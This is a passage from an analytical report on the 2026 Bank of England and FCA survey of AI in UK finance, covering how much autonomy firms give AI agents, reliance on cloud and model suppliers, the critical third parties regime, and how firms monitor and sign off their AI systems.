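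These percentages add up to 150% because a firm can have agents at several levels. The average firm with agents reported about two levels. At least 46% of respondents have an agent above the lowest level, and the share would be 70% (46 + 22 + 2) if no firm had agents at more than one of the three higher levels. So between 10% and 34% of respondents have agents only for decision support. The share is probably nearer 34%, since a firm that gives one agent conditional autonomy is likely to have others that follow simpler rules.

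The middle two levels are hard to tell apart. If a bank lets its agent make refunds of up to £50 and sends larger ones to an employee, the agent is acting within rules set in advance, but it also needs approval for certain actions. One bank might report this as constrained execution and another as conditional autonomy. Decision support is easier to distinguish from the other levels, because the agent takes no actions itself.

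The 2% with broad autonomy represents only two firms. Even if the 105 firms had been a random sample of the industry, the share of all firms with such agents could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.2% to about 7%. Broad autonomy was therefore rare in July 2026, but the estimate is too imprecise to be a good baseline for measuring growth.

DIGIT writes that most deployments support human decisions. This is very likely true, but it doesn't follow from the four percentages, which are shares of firms rather than of agents.

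### What firms use agents for

The most widely deployed agents are for enterprise productivity and coding. A productivity agent might collect the figures for a monthly report, draft it and send it round for comment. A coding agent might find a fault in a bank's app, write a correction and test it. In both cases, an employee can review the work before it affects a customer, and can usually undo it.

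Far fewer firms let agents deal with customers. DIGIT reports that 16% of respondents (about 17 firms) use them for automated customer communications, and 34% (about 36 firms) either use them for this or plan to. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, told Reuters in December 2025 that early consumer-facing applications would arrive "in earnest" early in 2026, as The Star reported. By July about one firm in six had automated some of its communications, and many of the others were still planning to. In November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which firms with such plans can consult.

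The figures are lower for activities where a mistake could directly cost somebody money. No more than 9% of respondents, about nine firms, were using agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, or planned to within the next year. Approving a customer outcome could mean granting a loan or settling an insurance claim. The £45 refund would probably count as initiating a payment, so hardly any of the 105 firms expect to let an agent make it by the summer of 2027.

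Firms let agents act, but mostly where little depends on a single action. At 46% of firms, agents already carry out actions. If the 9% is a ceiling for each of the three activities separately, and different firms chose each one, up to 27% of firms could be planning at least one. That would still leave at least 19% with agents that carry out actions but never trade, pay or approve anything for a customer. Those agents presumably do things like updating records, opening IT requests and changing code.

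Other research on large banks has similar findings. Evident, a research firm that studies how banks use AI, found that banks were promising more from agents than they delivered. Even when the US banks BNY and Capital One launch such tools, they keep people involved at every step, according to *Evident*, Finadium's summary of the research.

The executives who spoke to Evident gave different reasons for going slowly. One said that the bank's risk team was already overwhelmed trying to stop employees from accidentally giving AI too much access to sensitive data or clients' money. Another found it hard to understand why agents act as they do, and a third had trouble connecting them to the bank's mainframes and other software. Banks can solve the third problem by spending money on engineering. The other two may get worse as agents take on longer and more complicated tasks, because there is more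 to check.

### Why don't banks and hedge funds let AI decide trades?

The Financial Times reported on 13 November 2026 that the American banks JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs and the American hedge funds Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to decide trades on its own. This is according to a summary on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* ("With three worries about AI trading in plain view, when will financial institutions hand over control?", 2026).

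The four firms in the Financial Times article certainly trade, and they still leave the decision to people. Their example is useful alongside the survey because many of the 105 respondents may hardly trade at all. A motor insurer or a small mortgage lender has few trades to give to an agent, so it would answer no however much it trusted the technology. If only 35 of the 105 firms traded regularly, and nine of those expected to let an agent execute trades, the share among firms that trade regularly would be 26%, not 9%.

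The four firms are apparently unwilling to let AI decide for itself what to buy or sell. This is narrower than a ban on automated trading. Banks and funds have used algorithms for decades to place orders without a person approving each one, but people chose and tested the strategies those algorithms follow.

Firms use AI heavily in the work leading up to a trade. Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use*, published two days after the survey, reports that some Citadel investment teams have built AI versions of themselves that can do research independently. Citadel encourages its fundamental investment teams, which study companies and their prospects, to use AI to challenge their ideas and prepare for meetings, but not to come up with investment theses independently. It also confines its agents to set computing environments. A Bridgewater partner said preventing autonomous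 agents from exposing the firm to security or operational risks was still an unsolved problem.

These firms are holding back even though they think agents are capable. Morgan's *Tale of two halves* reports that Ken Griffin, Citadel's chief executive, said agents were doing in hours or days what employees with PhDs do in weeks or months. In a simulation, JPMorgan's agents built investment portfolios that outperformed traditional ones. But the bank acknowledged risks such as crowded trading strategies, market manipulation and overconfidence in AI recommendations, according to EMARKETER's *JPMorgan’s AI agents outperformed traditional investment portfolios in a simulation*.

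Agents can also monitor trading without placing trades themselves. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank were looking at using them to watch for misconduct by traders, according to Bloomberg's *Deutsche Bank, Goldman Look to AI to Flag Trader Misconduct* (2026). Deutsche Bank was working with Google Cloud on a model that spots anomalies in orders, trades and market moves. Wrongly flagging an honest trade wastes an hour of a compliance officer's time, while an agent that places a bad trade can lose far more money than that before anyone notices.

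Traders expect this division of labour to last. They think the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships will keep them in work for a while (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). They have an interest in believing that machines can't replace them, but firms' current rules are consistent with their view. Regulators also worry that many trading agents acting at once could amplify market stress, a concern that a member of the FPC raised in November (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

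### What counts as an agent?

In *An agentic bank?*, an article published on the trade news site Risk.net two weeks before the survey, Alexander and Xiao (2026) advised readers to take claims of AI adoption "with a pinch of salt", partly because there is no clear definition. That objection also applies to the survey's 80% figure, because a firm that uses the word "agent" loosely can report agents that another firm would call something else.

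The Bank of England's own use of agents shows how common they are when people use the word broadly. It has 2,000 of them, about one for every three of its 5,800 employees, and expects to have 5,000, according to Technology Record's *Agentic AI marks new operational phase for financial services*. It seems unlikely that all 2,000 pursue goals with much independence. Many are probably small assistants set up for particular tasks, such as finding the right passage in a policy manual.

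Global Finance's *AI In Finance* quotes the view that there is "a fine line" between true agentic AI and a simple agent or robotic process automation. Robotic process automation is software that repeats a fixed series of steps, such as copying figures from an invoice into an accounting system. As an example of true agentic AI, the article gives Blue Buddy, an assistant at the bank BBVA in Peru that searches product manuals, regulations and internal procedures to answer employees' questions. A strict reader of the UK survey might not call Blue Buddy an agent, because an agent is supposed to do more than answer questions.

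The Banking Scene offers a stricter test, under which an agent must have some freedom to choose its tools. If someone has already fixed every step and tool, the system is closer to ordinary automation. Some of the 46% with constrained execution might not have agents under this test, depending on what their rules fix. A bank can cap refunds at £50 and let the agent decide how to investigate, or it can prescribe the whole investigation. Firms could report both as agents acting within rules set in advance.

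The survey's four levels mostly describe how closely people watch an agent, which is what a supervisor most needs to know. They show less about how capable the agents are, because how much a system chooses for itself is separate from how closely a person watches it. A standing order pays the rent every month with nobody watching, but it is not an agent because it makes no choices. A decision-support agent may choose every step of its research and still be unable to act without an employee.

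A loose definition of "agent" probably inflates the 80% figure more than the figures for trades and payments. A firm may be unsure whether its document assistant counts as an agent, but it should know whether it has allowed an agent to make trades or payments.

### The 2% from 2024 is a different 2%

The Bank of England's 2024 figure of 2% for full autonomy was a share of use cases, not firms, so the use of full autonomy may have changed even though the figures match.

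The 2024 percentage is a share of use cases, while the 2026 percentage is a share of firms. In 2024, 2% of use cases were fully autonomous. If firms had reported 1,000 use cases, those 20 autonomous ones could all have belonged to one bank or been spread among 20 firms. In 2026, two firms had broadly autonomous agents, but each might have had one or fifty. The number of fully autonomous systems could have risen or fallen sharply without changing either percentage.

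Another difference is that the 2024 question covered automated decisions by any kind of AI, while the 2% for 2026 covers only agents. A model that declines suspicious card payments without an employee's involvement could have counted as fully autonomous in 2024. It would not be included in the 2026 figure because it is not an agent, even if the bank still uses it.

Firms also reported in 2024 that 55% of use cases involved some automated decision-making, and that "24% of those" were semi-autonomous, meaning the AI could make a range of decisions but a person oversaw the critical or ambiguous ones. Read literally, this is 24% of the 55%, or about 13% of all use cases. One chart caption in the 2024 report calls the figures percentages of firms, but the text and the chart's title refer to use cases. Semi-autonomous use cases resemble the conditional autonomy of 2026, but for the same reasons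 we can't compare the 13% with the 22% of firms that reported it.

### Why do other surveys find much more autonomy?

On 3 December 2026, the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) published its first Trust in Agentic AI survey. EY and the research company Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 senior business and government leaders. According to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026), 41% said that agents at their organisations could make or approve material business decisions. Agents could start a financial transaction at 21% of organisations and sign contracts at 19%.

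EconoTimes also describes a smaller EY poll of 202 people in charge of AI at large listed US companies. Of these, 91% used agentic AI, and 85% of those users, or about 77% of the whole group, had some systems that worked without real-time human involvement.

Other surveys have found both higher and lower figures. According to CIO Dive, the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, found in June that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those, or about 58% of all the firms, gave them autonomy. But Fortune (2025) reported that only 6% of companies fully trusted agents to run their core business processes autonomously. That figure came from a Harvard Business Review Analytic Services survey whose sponsors included the automation company Workato.

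| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank and FCA, 2026 | 105 firms in UK finance | Agents that start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |
| Bank and FCA, 2026 | The same firms | Agents that initiate payments, including plans for the next year | 9% at most |
| EY and Oxford Economics, 2026 | 1,754 business and government leaders | Agents that can make or approve material decisions | 41% |
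| EY and Oxford Economics, 2026 | The same leaders | Agents that can initiate financial transactions | 21% |
| EY US poll, 2026 | 202 people in charge of AI at large companies | Some agentic systems without real-time human involvement | About 77% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, 2026 | Financial firms | Agents with autonomy | About 58% |
| Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, 2025 | 603 business and technology leaders | Full trust in agents to run core processes autonomously | 6% |

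Much of the difference comes from wording. EY's 41% and the 2% are not directly comparable, because an agent can make a material decision without having broad autonomy. For example, an insurer whose agent approves suppliers' invoices under strict rules could truthfully tell EY that an agent approves material decisions and tell the Bank that the agent has constrained execution. The 46% of UK firms with agents at the constrained execution level may be a better match for EY's 41%, although many of those agents probably make no material decisions.

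The gap between the UK figure and the Cloud Security Alliance's 93% narrows in a similar way. If "autonomy" means anything above decision support, the UK figure is between 46% and 70% of all respondents, or 58% to 88% of the firms that have agents. The upper end of that second range is five percentage points below 93%.

The gap between 77% and 2% probably has a lot to do with who starts the work. If a programmer at a bank gives a coding agent a task in the evening and reads the result the next morning, the agent has worked without real-time human involvement, so the bank could answer yes to EY's question. But the programmer started the task and decides whether to use the code, so the bank might well not call this broad autonomy. Most firms seem to have reasoned this way, since coding agents are among the most common kinds at UK firms and only two firms reported broad autonomy.

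The fairest comparison is on payments, where the two surveys use similar wording. In EY's survey, 21% of organisations have agents that can initiate financial transactions, while at most 9% of UK firms have or expect to have agents that initiate payments. This gap of at least 12 points is unlikely to be due to chance, because the margin of error on the difference would be about 6 points with random samples of these sizes.

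The type of organisation is a better explanation. EY surveyed leaders across business and government, and for many of them a financial transaction could be as small as an agent reordering printer paper. A bank moves other people's money, and its senior managers may have to answer personally to the FCA if something goes wrong. The country may matter too, because some of EY's respondents were not under UK rules. But neither sector nor country explains everything, since the Cloud Security Alliance also surveyed financial firms.

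The answers probably also depended on who was asking. A senior executive filling in a consultancy's survey may be describing what the organisation's agents could do, and has some reason to sound advanced. The UK firms were answering their own regulators and had more reason to sound cautious. EY also sells advice on managing AI, so it benefits from a finding that agents have more authority than their owners can control.

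## How dependent are firms on outside suppliers?

Outside suppliers did most of the work of developing or deploying 39% of the AI systems that firms reported in 2026, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022. DIGIT reports that the suppliers' share of systems that firms rated as high materiality rose from 35% in 2024 to 53% in 2026.

The share of machine learning that comes from outside suppliers has not risen in every survey. According to the Bank of England, the in-house share was 76% in 2019 and 83% in 2022, so the suppliers' share fell from 24% to 17%, although a separate Bank survey from 2020, on the effects of the pandemic, had suggested that banks were outsourcing more.

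The suppliers' share then nearly doubled in two years. In 2024 the Bank of England expected it to keep growing as models became more complex and outsourcing became cheaper. Generative AI fits that explanation. A small team at a bank can train a fraud model on the bank's own card payments, but very few banks could afford to train a model like the one behind ChatGPT, so they rent one. A change in the mix of respondents may also have contributed to the increase, because in 2022 suppliers provided 39% of the applications at investment firms but 4% at payment companies and market infrastructures.

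The smaller rise since 2024 has a lot to do with where firms have added AI. In 2024 suppliers provided 56% of the use cases in operations and IT, which works out at about 27% for all other areas combined. Operations and IT has since grown from 22% to 31% of the total. If neither rate had changed, the suppliers' share would now be

0.31 × 56% + 0.69 × 27% ≈ 36%

which is half of the rise from 33% to 39%. The other half must come from something else, such as firms buying more of their AI within each area or different firms answering.

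### Are bought-in systems more important than in-house ones?

The 53% figure means that suppliers provide about half of the systems that firms rate as most important. It doesn't measure how often firms give third-party systems that rating, which also depends on the share of all systems rated that highly. That share was about 7% in 2026 and 16% in 2024.

Suppose that firms had reported exactly 1,000 systems in 2026. Suppliers would have provided 390 of them and firms would have built the other 610. Seventy systems would have a high rating, and 53% of those, or 37, would be third-party. So 37 of the 390 third-party systems would be high materiality (9.5%), compared with 33 of the 610 in-house ones (5.4%). The same steps work for 2024:

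| Per 1,000 systems | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party systems | 330 | 390 |
| High-materiality systems among them | 56 (17%) | 37 (9.5%) |
| In-house systems | 670 | 610 |
| High-materiality systems among them | 104 (15.5%) | 33 (5.4%) |

The share of systems that are high materiality fell for both third-party and in-house systems, as we would expect if firms have added many minor tools. But it fell much further for in-house systems. In 2024 a third-party system was only slightly more likely than an in-house one to be high materiality, and by 2026 it was about 1.8 times as likely.

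These rates are approximate because the published percentages are rounded. The Bank's 2024 report directly gives the rate for third-party use cases as 16% instead of 17%, so the two groups may have been even closer that year. But rounding can't explain the gap in 2026. If the overall share of high ratings was 6.5% or 7.5%, both rates would change in proportion and the ratio between them would stay the same. Rounding in the other two figures could only put the ratio between 1.7 and just over 1.8.

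Third-party systems rose from 35% of firms' high-materiality systems in 2024 to 53% in 2026. Wraight reports that the total number of high-materiality systems also grew, so the number from third parties rose by at least half. The number of high-materiality in-house systems may have fallen, since it rose only if the total grew by more than 38%.

Some firms probably now trust suppliers with work that they used to do themselves, but the gap could also have opened in other ways. For example, if a bank's employees have built dozens of small assistants for their own teams, those assistants count as in-house systems and lower the in-house rate, even though what the bank buys has not changed.

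Suppliers could provide a larger share of high-materiality systems than of all systems even if no firm treated bought and built systems differently. Suppose that large banks report 500 systems, build 400 of them and rate 3% of each kind as high materiality. Small firms report another 500, buy 300 of them and rate 11% of each kind as high, because a firm with only five systems probably relies on most of them. Suppliers then provide 40% of all systems and 51% of the high-materiality ones, and 7% of all systems are rated high. These figures almost exactly match the survey's. The regulators could check this explanation by publishing the rates for large and small firms separately.

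In any of these cases, suppliers provide more than half of the AI that matters most to the firms that answered, even without counting the computers that firms rent to run their in-house systems.

### Who provides the computing?

Most firms rent at least some of the computing power they need for AI. In 2026, 98% of respondents used at least one of the three largest providers, which together accounted for 79% of the cloud and compute relationships that firms reported. A relationship is one firm's use of one provider, so a bank that rents from both Amazon and Microsoft has two.

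The earlier surveys also measured concentration, but in different ways. In the 2022 report, the top two providers accounted for 75% of the firms that used cloud services, and the top provider alone for 43%. In 2024 the regulators asked each firm to list its three main providers of cloud services, of models and of data, then calculated each provider's share of the names listed. The top three cloud providers accounted for 73%.

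These measures can differ widely for the same market. If 100 firms all rent from Amazon, and each also rents from a different small company, Amazon serves 100% of firms but has only 50% of the relationships. So we can't tell from the figures of 75%, 73% and 79% whether cloud computing has become more concentrated. All three show that a few companies dominate it, which was already clear in 2022, when respondents named only ten cloud providers in total.

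The supply of models was much less concentrated at first. In 2022 respondents named 36 outside providers of models, none of which served more than 7% of firms. By 2024 the top three accounted for 44% of all mentions, up from 18% in 2022 by the Bank's comparison. Many firms had presumably stopped buying models from small specialists, or started buying from a few large AI companies as well.

Some concentration may be good for an individual firm. A large cloud company can spend far more on security and back-up equipment than a medium-sized building society, so moving to the cloud may make the building society's systems more reliable. But those systems then fail at the same time as those of other firms that use the same supplier, which is why firms and the Bank treat supplier failure as a risk to the whole financial system.

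Firms also depend on companies they have no contract with. Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026) points out that different software providers may use the same underlying model or cloud service. An insurer could buy its chatbot, document reader and fraud checks from three companies, believing that this spread its risk, and still lose all three at once if the shared model or service failed.

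### Could firms leave a supplier if they had to?

Using a large provider poses little danger to a firm that can manage without it. Resultsense, a website that covered the survey, reports that the results include 169 supplier relationships. Firms rated 37% of them, about 63, as both highly critical and hard to replace. They had a tested exit plan for 35% of those, or about 22.

That leaves about 41 relationships, almost a quarter of the 169, in which a firm relies on a supplier for something critical, would struggle to replace that supplier and has not tested an exit plan. Some of those firms will have an untested plan, and others may have none.

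An exit plan sets out how a firm would stop using a supplier without letting its own customers down. Suppose an insurer uses a supplier's model to read claims and pick out the simple ones for quick payment. Its plan should include a possible replacement, how the insurer would get its data back, how long the change would take and who would read the claims in the meantime. It should also cover both slow and sudden exits, because the insurer may have a year to leave if the supplier doubles its prices but only a weekend if the supplier goes bankrupt.

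The cheapest way to test the plan is to have the managers concerned talk it through together. They will catch problems such as an out-of-date phone number or a missing contract, but only if one of them thinks of it. To find out whether the plan works, the insurer would have to send claims through the replacement. That means signing a contract with a second supplier, connecting its software and paying both companies during the test.

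Changing suppliers is harder with AI than with other kinds of software. A customer's balance should stay the same when the insurer moves a database from one cloud to another, but a new model may pick out different claims than the old one did. Instructions that staff wrote for the old model may also work badly with the new one. The insurer has to check again that the results are accurate and fair, which could take longer than the move itself.

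A firm also can't test every part of its plan for switching suppliers on its own. The replacement may run on the same cloud as the original. If a large provider fails, hundreds of firms may try to move to its competitors in the same week, and a plan that worked when one insurer tested it could fail because the competitors lack the capacity.

So some of the 22 tested plans might not work in a crisis, especially since firms can decide for themselves what counts as a test. Still, firms have tested a plan for about a third of these suppliers, which are by definition the hardest to replace. The numbers are small, however, and a dozen more tests would have raised the share above half.

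Only 27% of respondents hold AI suppliers to tougher resilience requirements. In 2024, some firms told the regulators that they assessed third-party AI under their existing frameworks, while others added conditions specific to AI. A bank that already makes every important supplier prove that it can recover from an outage may see no reason to ask more of an AI company, so the low figure may partly reflect strict existing requirements. But ordinary requirements may not cover a supplier that retires a model or changes how it behaves through an automatic update.

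### What puts firms off buying AI?

In 2026, respondents most often named information security and operational resilience as a major constraint on using third-party AI (40% of respondents), followed by limited transparency (34%).

Security is a concern because firms may send customers' private information to outside models. A complaint that a bank wants summarised, for example, may contain an account number and details of an illness or a divorce. The bank then depends on the supplier to protect that information, as well as to keep the service running. Transparency is also a concern, and firms report knowing far less about suppliers' systems than about their own. A supplier may refuse to say what data it trained a model on, or how it tested the model, to keep that information from competitors.

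These answers show that firms are aware of the risks, but their concerns have not stopped them from buying. The third-party share of high-materiality systems, where we would expect security and transparency to matter most, rose by 18 percentage points in two years. Firms with these concerns may buy less than they otherwise would. They may also buy anyway because they can't build anything as good.

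### What can the regulators do about suppliers?

Financial regulators have traditionally dealt with suppliers through the firms that use them. The PRA can tell a bank to manage its cloud provider better, but for a long time it had no direct power over the provider. Many banks might each ask Amazon about its back-up arrangements, but no regulator could require Amazon to disclose more than it chose to.

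The *critical third parties* regime, which Parliament created in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, changes this. The Treasury designates companies one by one, after consulting the regulators and third parties (Regulation Tomorrow, *Government announces first CTP designations*, 2026). It makes each designation under section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Lewis Silkin, *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime*, 2026). It can designate a supplier if a disruption or failure of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system, or confidence in it.

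The regulators published their final rules in November 2024, and these took effect on 1 January 2025. They applied to no companies for the next 18 months because the Treasury had not designated any. On 10 July 2026 it announced the first four: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The Bank, the PRA and the FCA began overseeing them on 13 July. According to *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026), an article by the UK technology industry's trade association, techUK, this was the first time that UK financial regulators had supervised companies outside financial services.

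On 17 November, the Treasury named a second group of five critical third parties: BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). They supply the financial sector with investment software, market data and payment technology, among other things. There are now nine critical third parties, and the government expects the number to stay small.

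A designated company must meet resilience rules that the three regulators set and enforce. It must identify and manage risks to the critical services it supplies to UK financial firms. FindKnowDo's *UK Regulators to Begin Overseeing Systemically Important Vendors* adds that it must communicate openly and promptly with regulators and client firms, especially during a major incident. If a cloud service fails, for example, the provider should quickly tell the banks that use it how long the disruption is likely to last.

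The regulators oversee only the services that the financial system depends on, so they have no say over Amazon's shop, for example. Designation does not license or endorse a supplier, and firms remain responsible for checking suppliers, managing the risks and planning for failure. If a cloud provider goes down and a bank's customers can't pay their rent, the FCA can still ask the bank why it had no alternative.

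When the regulators consulted on the regime's rules, providers generally wanted to keep their compliance costs down, while firms wanted providers to be more accountable and share more information. *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (Financial News, 2026) reports that both have until 19 January 2027 to comment on how the regulators should recover the cost of oversight.

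It is too early to say whether the regime has made cloud services more reliable. Oversight began 18 days before the 2026 survey's 31 July deadline, so firms responded before it could have had much effect. The 2028 edition, if there is one, will be a better test.

### Does the regime cover companies that make AI models?

None of the nine is mainly an AI model maker, like OpenAI or Anthropic. A model maker could qualify under the law if enough firms relied on it for important services, and the Treasury can add companies at any time.

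The regime probably reaches some models indirectly. Google makes its own models, and the large cloud companies also sell access to models made by others. If a bank uses a model through a designated cloud provider, oversight may cover the computers that the model runs on, depending on which services the regulators count as systemic. If the bank buys the same model directly from its maker, the maker has no duties under the regime, even if it runs the model on a designated company's cloud.

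Even where the regime applies, it covers the resilience of a service, not the quality of a model's answers. A model that never goes down could still give bad advice about pensions, and the firm using it remains responsible for checking its answers.

The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026), published the day after oversight began, warned that several large AI models and cloud providers were becoming "systemically critical" to financial firms but were outside direct regulatory oversight. It recommended that the Treasury and the regulators assess critical AI and cloud providers, and that the government designate them under the regime where appropriate. techUK took this to cover at least cloud AI services, and perhaps later the companies that make the most advanced models, although the plan does not say so directly.

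There is a reasonable case for waiting. Most of the AI that firms use is still of low or medium importance to them. If a writing assistant stopped working for a day, employees would have to write their own emails, but no bank would fail. The case gets weaker as suppliers take over more of the high-materiality systems. The regulators could settle much of the argument if they knew which models those systems use, including the ones hidden inside other companies' software. They may be starting to look more widely. As part of the consultation on costs, they asked for income figures from companies that think they are likely to be designated, as well as from those already on the list.

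### Do firms need to own their technology?

On 25 November 2026, a month after the survey, techUK published a report on *sovereignty*, its term for how far UK firms control the technology they depend on. It argued that "UK financial services don't need to own the tech stack to be sovereign", where the "tech stack" is everything from the data centre to the app on a customer's phone. *The Sovereignty Dividend* (2026), techUK's summary for the launch, says sovereignty lies in the capability, control and choice that firms have "at proportionate cost".

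Relying on outside suppliers makes sense on cost. A building society with 300 employees would not build data centres or train a large language model, and its customers would bear the expense if it did. But it needs to be able to keep serving them if a supplier changes its terms, retires a model or has an outage. techUK's recommendations are mostly practical steps towards this. It recommends that firms write contracts that cover what happens when a supplier withdraws a model, and design their systems so that they can replace one part without rebuilding the rest. It also wants less duplication in firms' checks on suppliers, which would help small technology companies that can't afford to answer many long questionnaires.

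techUK is not a neutral party. Its members include Microsoft, Google, IBM and Nvidia, and the software company MariaDB sponsored the launch. Companies that rent out technology have an obvious interest in persuading customers that they needn't own it. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and some of the recommendations would make it easier for customers to leave techUK's own members. But it is a good reason to check the argument against what firms say about themselves.

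The exit-plan figures support techUK's advice and suggest that firms have yet to take it. At the launch, techUK proposed to discuss safeguards that firms "can test and evidence". By that standard, firms have control in about 22 of the 63 relationships where they need it most. In the others, they may formally be able to change supplier, but nobody knows whether they could do so in time.

How much choice firms have is also debatable. techUK writes of "existing market choice", whereas the government wrote in its plan that UK banks had "no viable option" except to depend on a handful of international companies for AI and cloud computing. Both could be right. A bank can choose between three or four large cloud companies, which is enough to bargain over prices and to survive the failure of one, but it can't easily do without all of them.

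The payment company Form3 shows that a firm can be technically independent of any single provider. According to Wraight, it runs its services on several clouds at once, so that payments should continue if one fails. This is much stronger protection than an exit plan, because the alternative is already running. It is also expensive, and makes more sense for a company whose whole business is moving payments than for a wealth manager with a tool that drafts letters.

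Being able to switch providers does not solve every problem. American law can require US cloud companies to hand over data they store in other countries, so a bank that moves from one American provider to another still faces that risk. Ownership, or at least the owner's nationality, does matter here. A House of Lords Library briefing on digital sovereignty cites a definition of agency as being able to make a "deliberate decision" instead of being forced into something by circumstances. A bank meets that definition if it has weighed this legal risk and still chosen an American cloud, but not if it has never found out whether it could leave.

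## How do firms understand and control the AI they run?

Nearly every firm in the survey checks an AI system before using it, but far fewer keep checking it afterwards. The table lists the controls a lender could apply over the life of a tool that recommends which loan applications to accept, and the share of firms that reported each control in 2026. The 94% and the figures of about half come from DIGIT, and the others from Resultsense.

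| Control | What the lender would do | Firms reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Firm-wide policy, principles or standards | Write down what staff may use AI for and who decides | 94% |
| Vendor due diligence | Check the supplier's security, finances and testing before signing a contract | Over 90% |
| Pre-launch review | Try the tool on past applications before it affects a customer | Over 90% |
| Human sign-off | Have a person approve the tool, or its recommendations, before they take effect | Over 90% |
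| Ongoing monitoring | Track the live tool's results for signs of trouble | About half |
| Leakage testing | Try to make the tool reveal confidential information, such as another applicant's salary | About half |
| Periodic review | Re-examine the tool on a schedule and decide whether to keep it | About half |
| Incident playbook | Agree in advance who switches the tool off and who tells customers if it goes wrong | Under half |

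If over 90% of firms review AI systems before launch and about half monitor them afterwards, then roughly 40% or more review their systems but don't monitor them after launch. That is about 42 of the 105 full-survey respondents, too many to be explained by a few people misreading the question.

A launch is a natural time to check an AI system, because the risk department can delay the project until someone signs the form. A year later, the project team has moved on and nobody is waiting for a signature. Monitoring also costs money for as long as the system runs.

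If a firm could answer yes to the monitoring question because it monitored a single system, about half of the firms don't monitor even their most important one. If the question meant most of a firm's systems, those that answered no could reasonably reply that most don't matter enough to monitor, since firms gave only about 7% of their systems a high materiality rating. A tool that tidies up meeting notes, for example, doesn't need a monthly report.

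A tool can pass every test before launch and get worse afterwards. If the lender trained its tool on loans from years of low interest rates, the tool may have learned that a household earning £45,000 can usually afford a certain loan. When mortgage payments rise, the household has less to spare, but the tool keeps recommending the loan. Statisticians call this *drift*. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), the FCA expects firms to understand drift, monitor their models and improve them in response.

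Many firms without an AI incident playbook surely have a general plan for computer failures. That plan would help if an AI loan tool stopped working, but perhaps not if the tool kept running and started rejecting good applicants. An employee who noticed the problem might not know whether she was allowed to switch the tool off, or who would process the applications if she did.

### What do firms measure once a system is live?

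Resultsense reports that 85% of firms use user feedback to judge how well their AI performs. Only 39% measure its impact on customers, and 34% use risk metrics, which could include error rates, financial losses or security incidents.

User feedback is easy to collect and often useful. Staff will quickly report that a tool is slow or invents facts. But they can report only what they see, and feedback from users of a loan tool comes from the lender's employees rather than from loan applicants.

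Suppose 1,000 people apply, all of whom would repay. Of these, 900 have long UK credit histories and 100 have recently moved to the country. The tool recommends accepting 90% of the first group but only 60% of the second, perhaps because few of the past borrowers in its training data were new arrivals. Staff rate the tool 4.6 out of 5 because it saves them an hour a day and its explanations are in clear English.

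The tool has wrongly turned down 40 of the 100 new arrivals, and nobody asks them for feedback. The error is also hard to see in the overall figures, because the tool accepts 870 of the 1,000 good applicants (87%), only three percentage points lower than if it had treated both groups alike. The lender never learns that the 40 would have repaid, because it never lent to them.

To find the problem, the lender would have to compare acceptance rates between groups and check whether ability to repay explains the difference. It could also lend to a small random sample of the people the tool turned down and see how many repay, though it would lose money on those who don't. Measuring "customer impact" may not be enough, because a firm could record an average wait of two minutes and a satisfaction score for successful applicants and still miss the 40.

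The 39% figure is less worrying for firms that use AI only for internal work. A tool that helps programmers find bugs has little direct effect on customers, so there is not much to measure. This is a weaker reason for not having risk metrics, because an internal tool can still leak data or introduce a fault.

In 2024, according to the Bank of England, 88% of firms using AI monitored accuracy, precision, recall and sensitivity, 74% monitored operational efficiency, and 72% monitored robustness and stability. These measures work well for models that sort things into categories. Suppose a fraud model checks 10,000 card payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. It flags 150 payments and is right about 90 of them:

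- Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent: 90/150 = 60%.
- Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of fraudulent payments that the model flags: 90/100 = 90%.
- Accuracy is the share of all payments that the model gets right: (90 + 9,840)/10,000 = 99.3%.

A bank needs more than one of these, because a model that never flagged anything would catch no fraud and still be 99% accurate.

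Generative AI now makes up 56% of systems, and recall is much harder to calculate for output such as a letter to a customer. Asking users whether the letter was good is an obvious substitute, which may be why user feedback is so common in 2026. However, the two surveys seem to have asked different questions, so we can't conclude that firms have stopped measuring accuracy.

### How much does human sign-off protect against mistakes?

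An employee who reads every recommendation from the loan tool may catch errors that no metric would reveal. But if the tool handles 300 applications a day and she works seven hours, she has 84 seconds for each. If one recommendation in a hundred is wrong, she has to find three mistakes among the 300. After a few weeks of agreeing with the tool, she will probably read less carefully.

In February, *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that industry participants saw traditional validation and controls coming under strain as generative and agentic systems moved into core processes. In May, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, thought keeping overall accountability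 was more important than keeping a human in the loop.

An accountable person answers for the system's results, whether or not they approved each one. An accountable manager at the lender might approve no loans herself, but she would have to notice that the tool was turning down new arrivals and act on it. She can't do that without monitoring, so sign-off at over 90% of firms doesn't make up for monitoring at half of them.

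In 2024, 84% of firms using AI had one or more people accountable for their AI framework. When asked who was accountable for individual uses and their outputs, 72% of firms using or planning to use AI named executive leadership, 64% named developers and data scientists, and 57% named the business users. Most firms named three or more people or bodies. Sharing the work makes sense because programmers know things about a model that executives don't, but if three people are accountable for a loan tool, each may assume that another is watching it.

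### How well do firms understand their systems?

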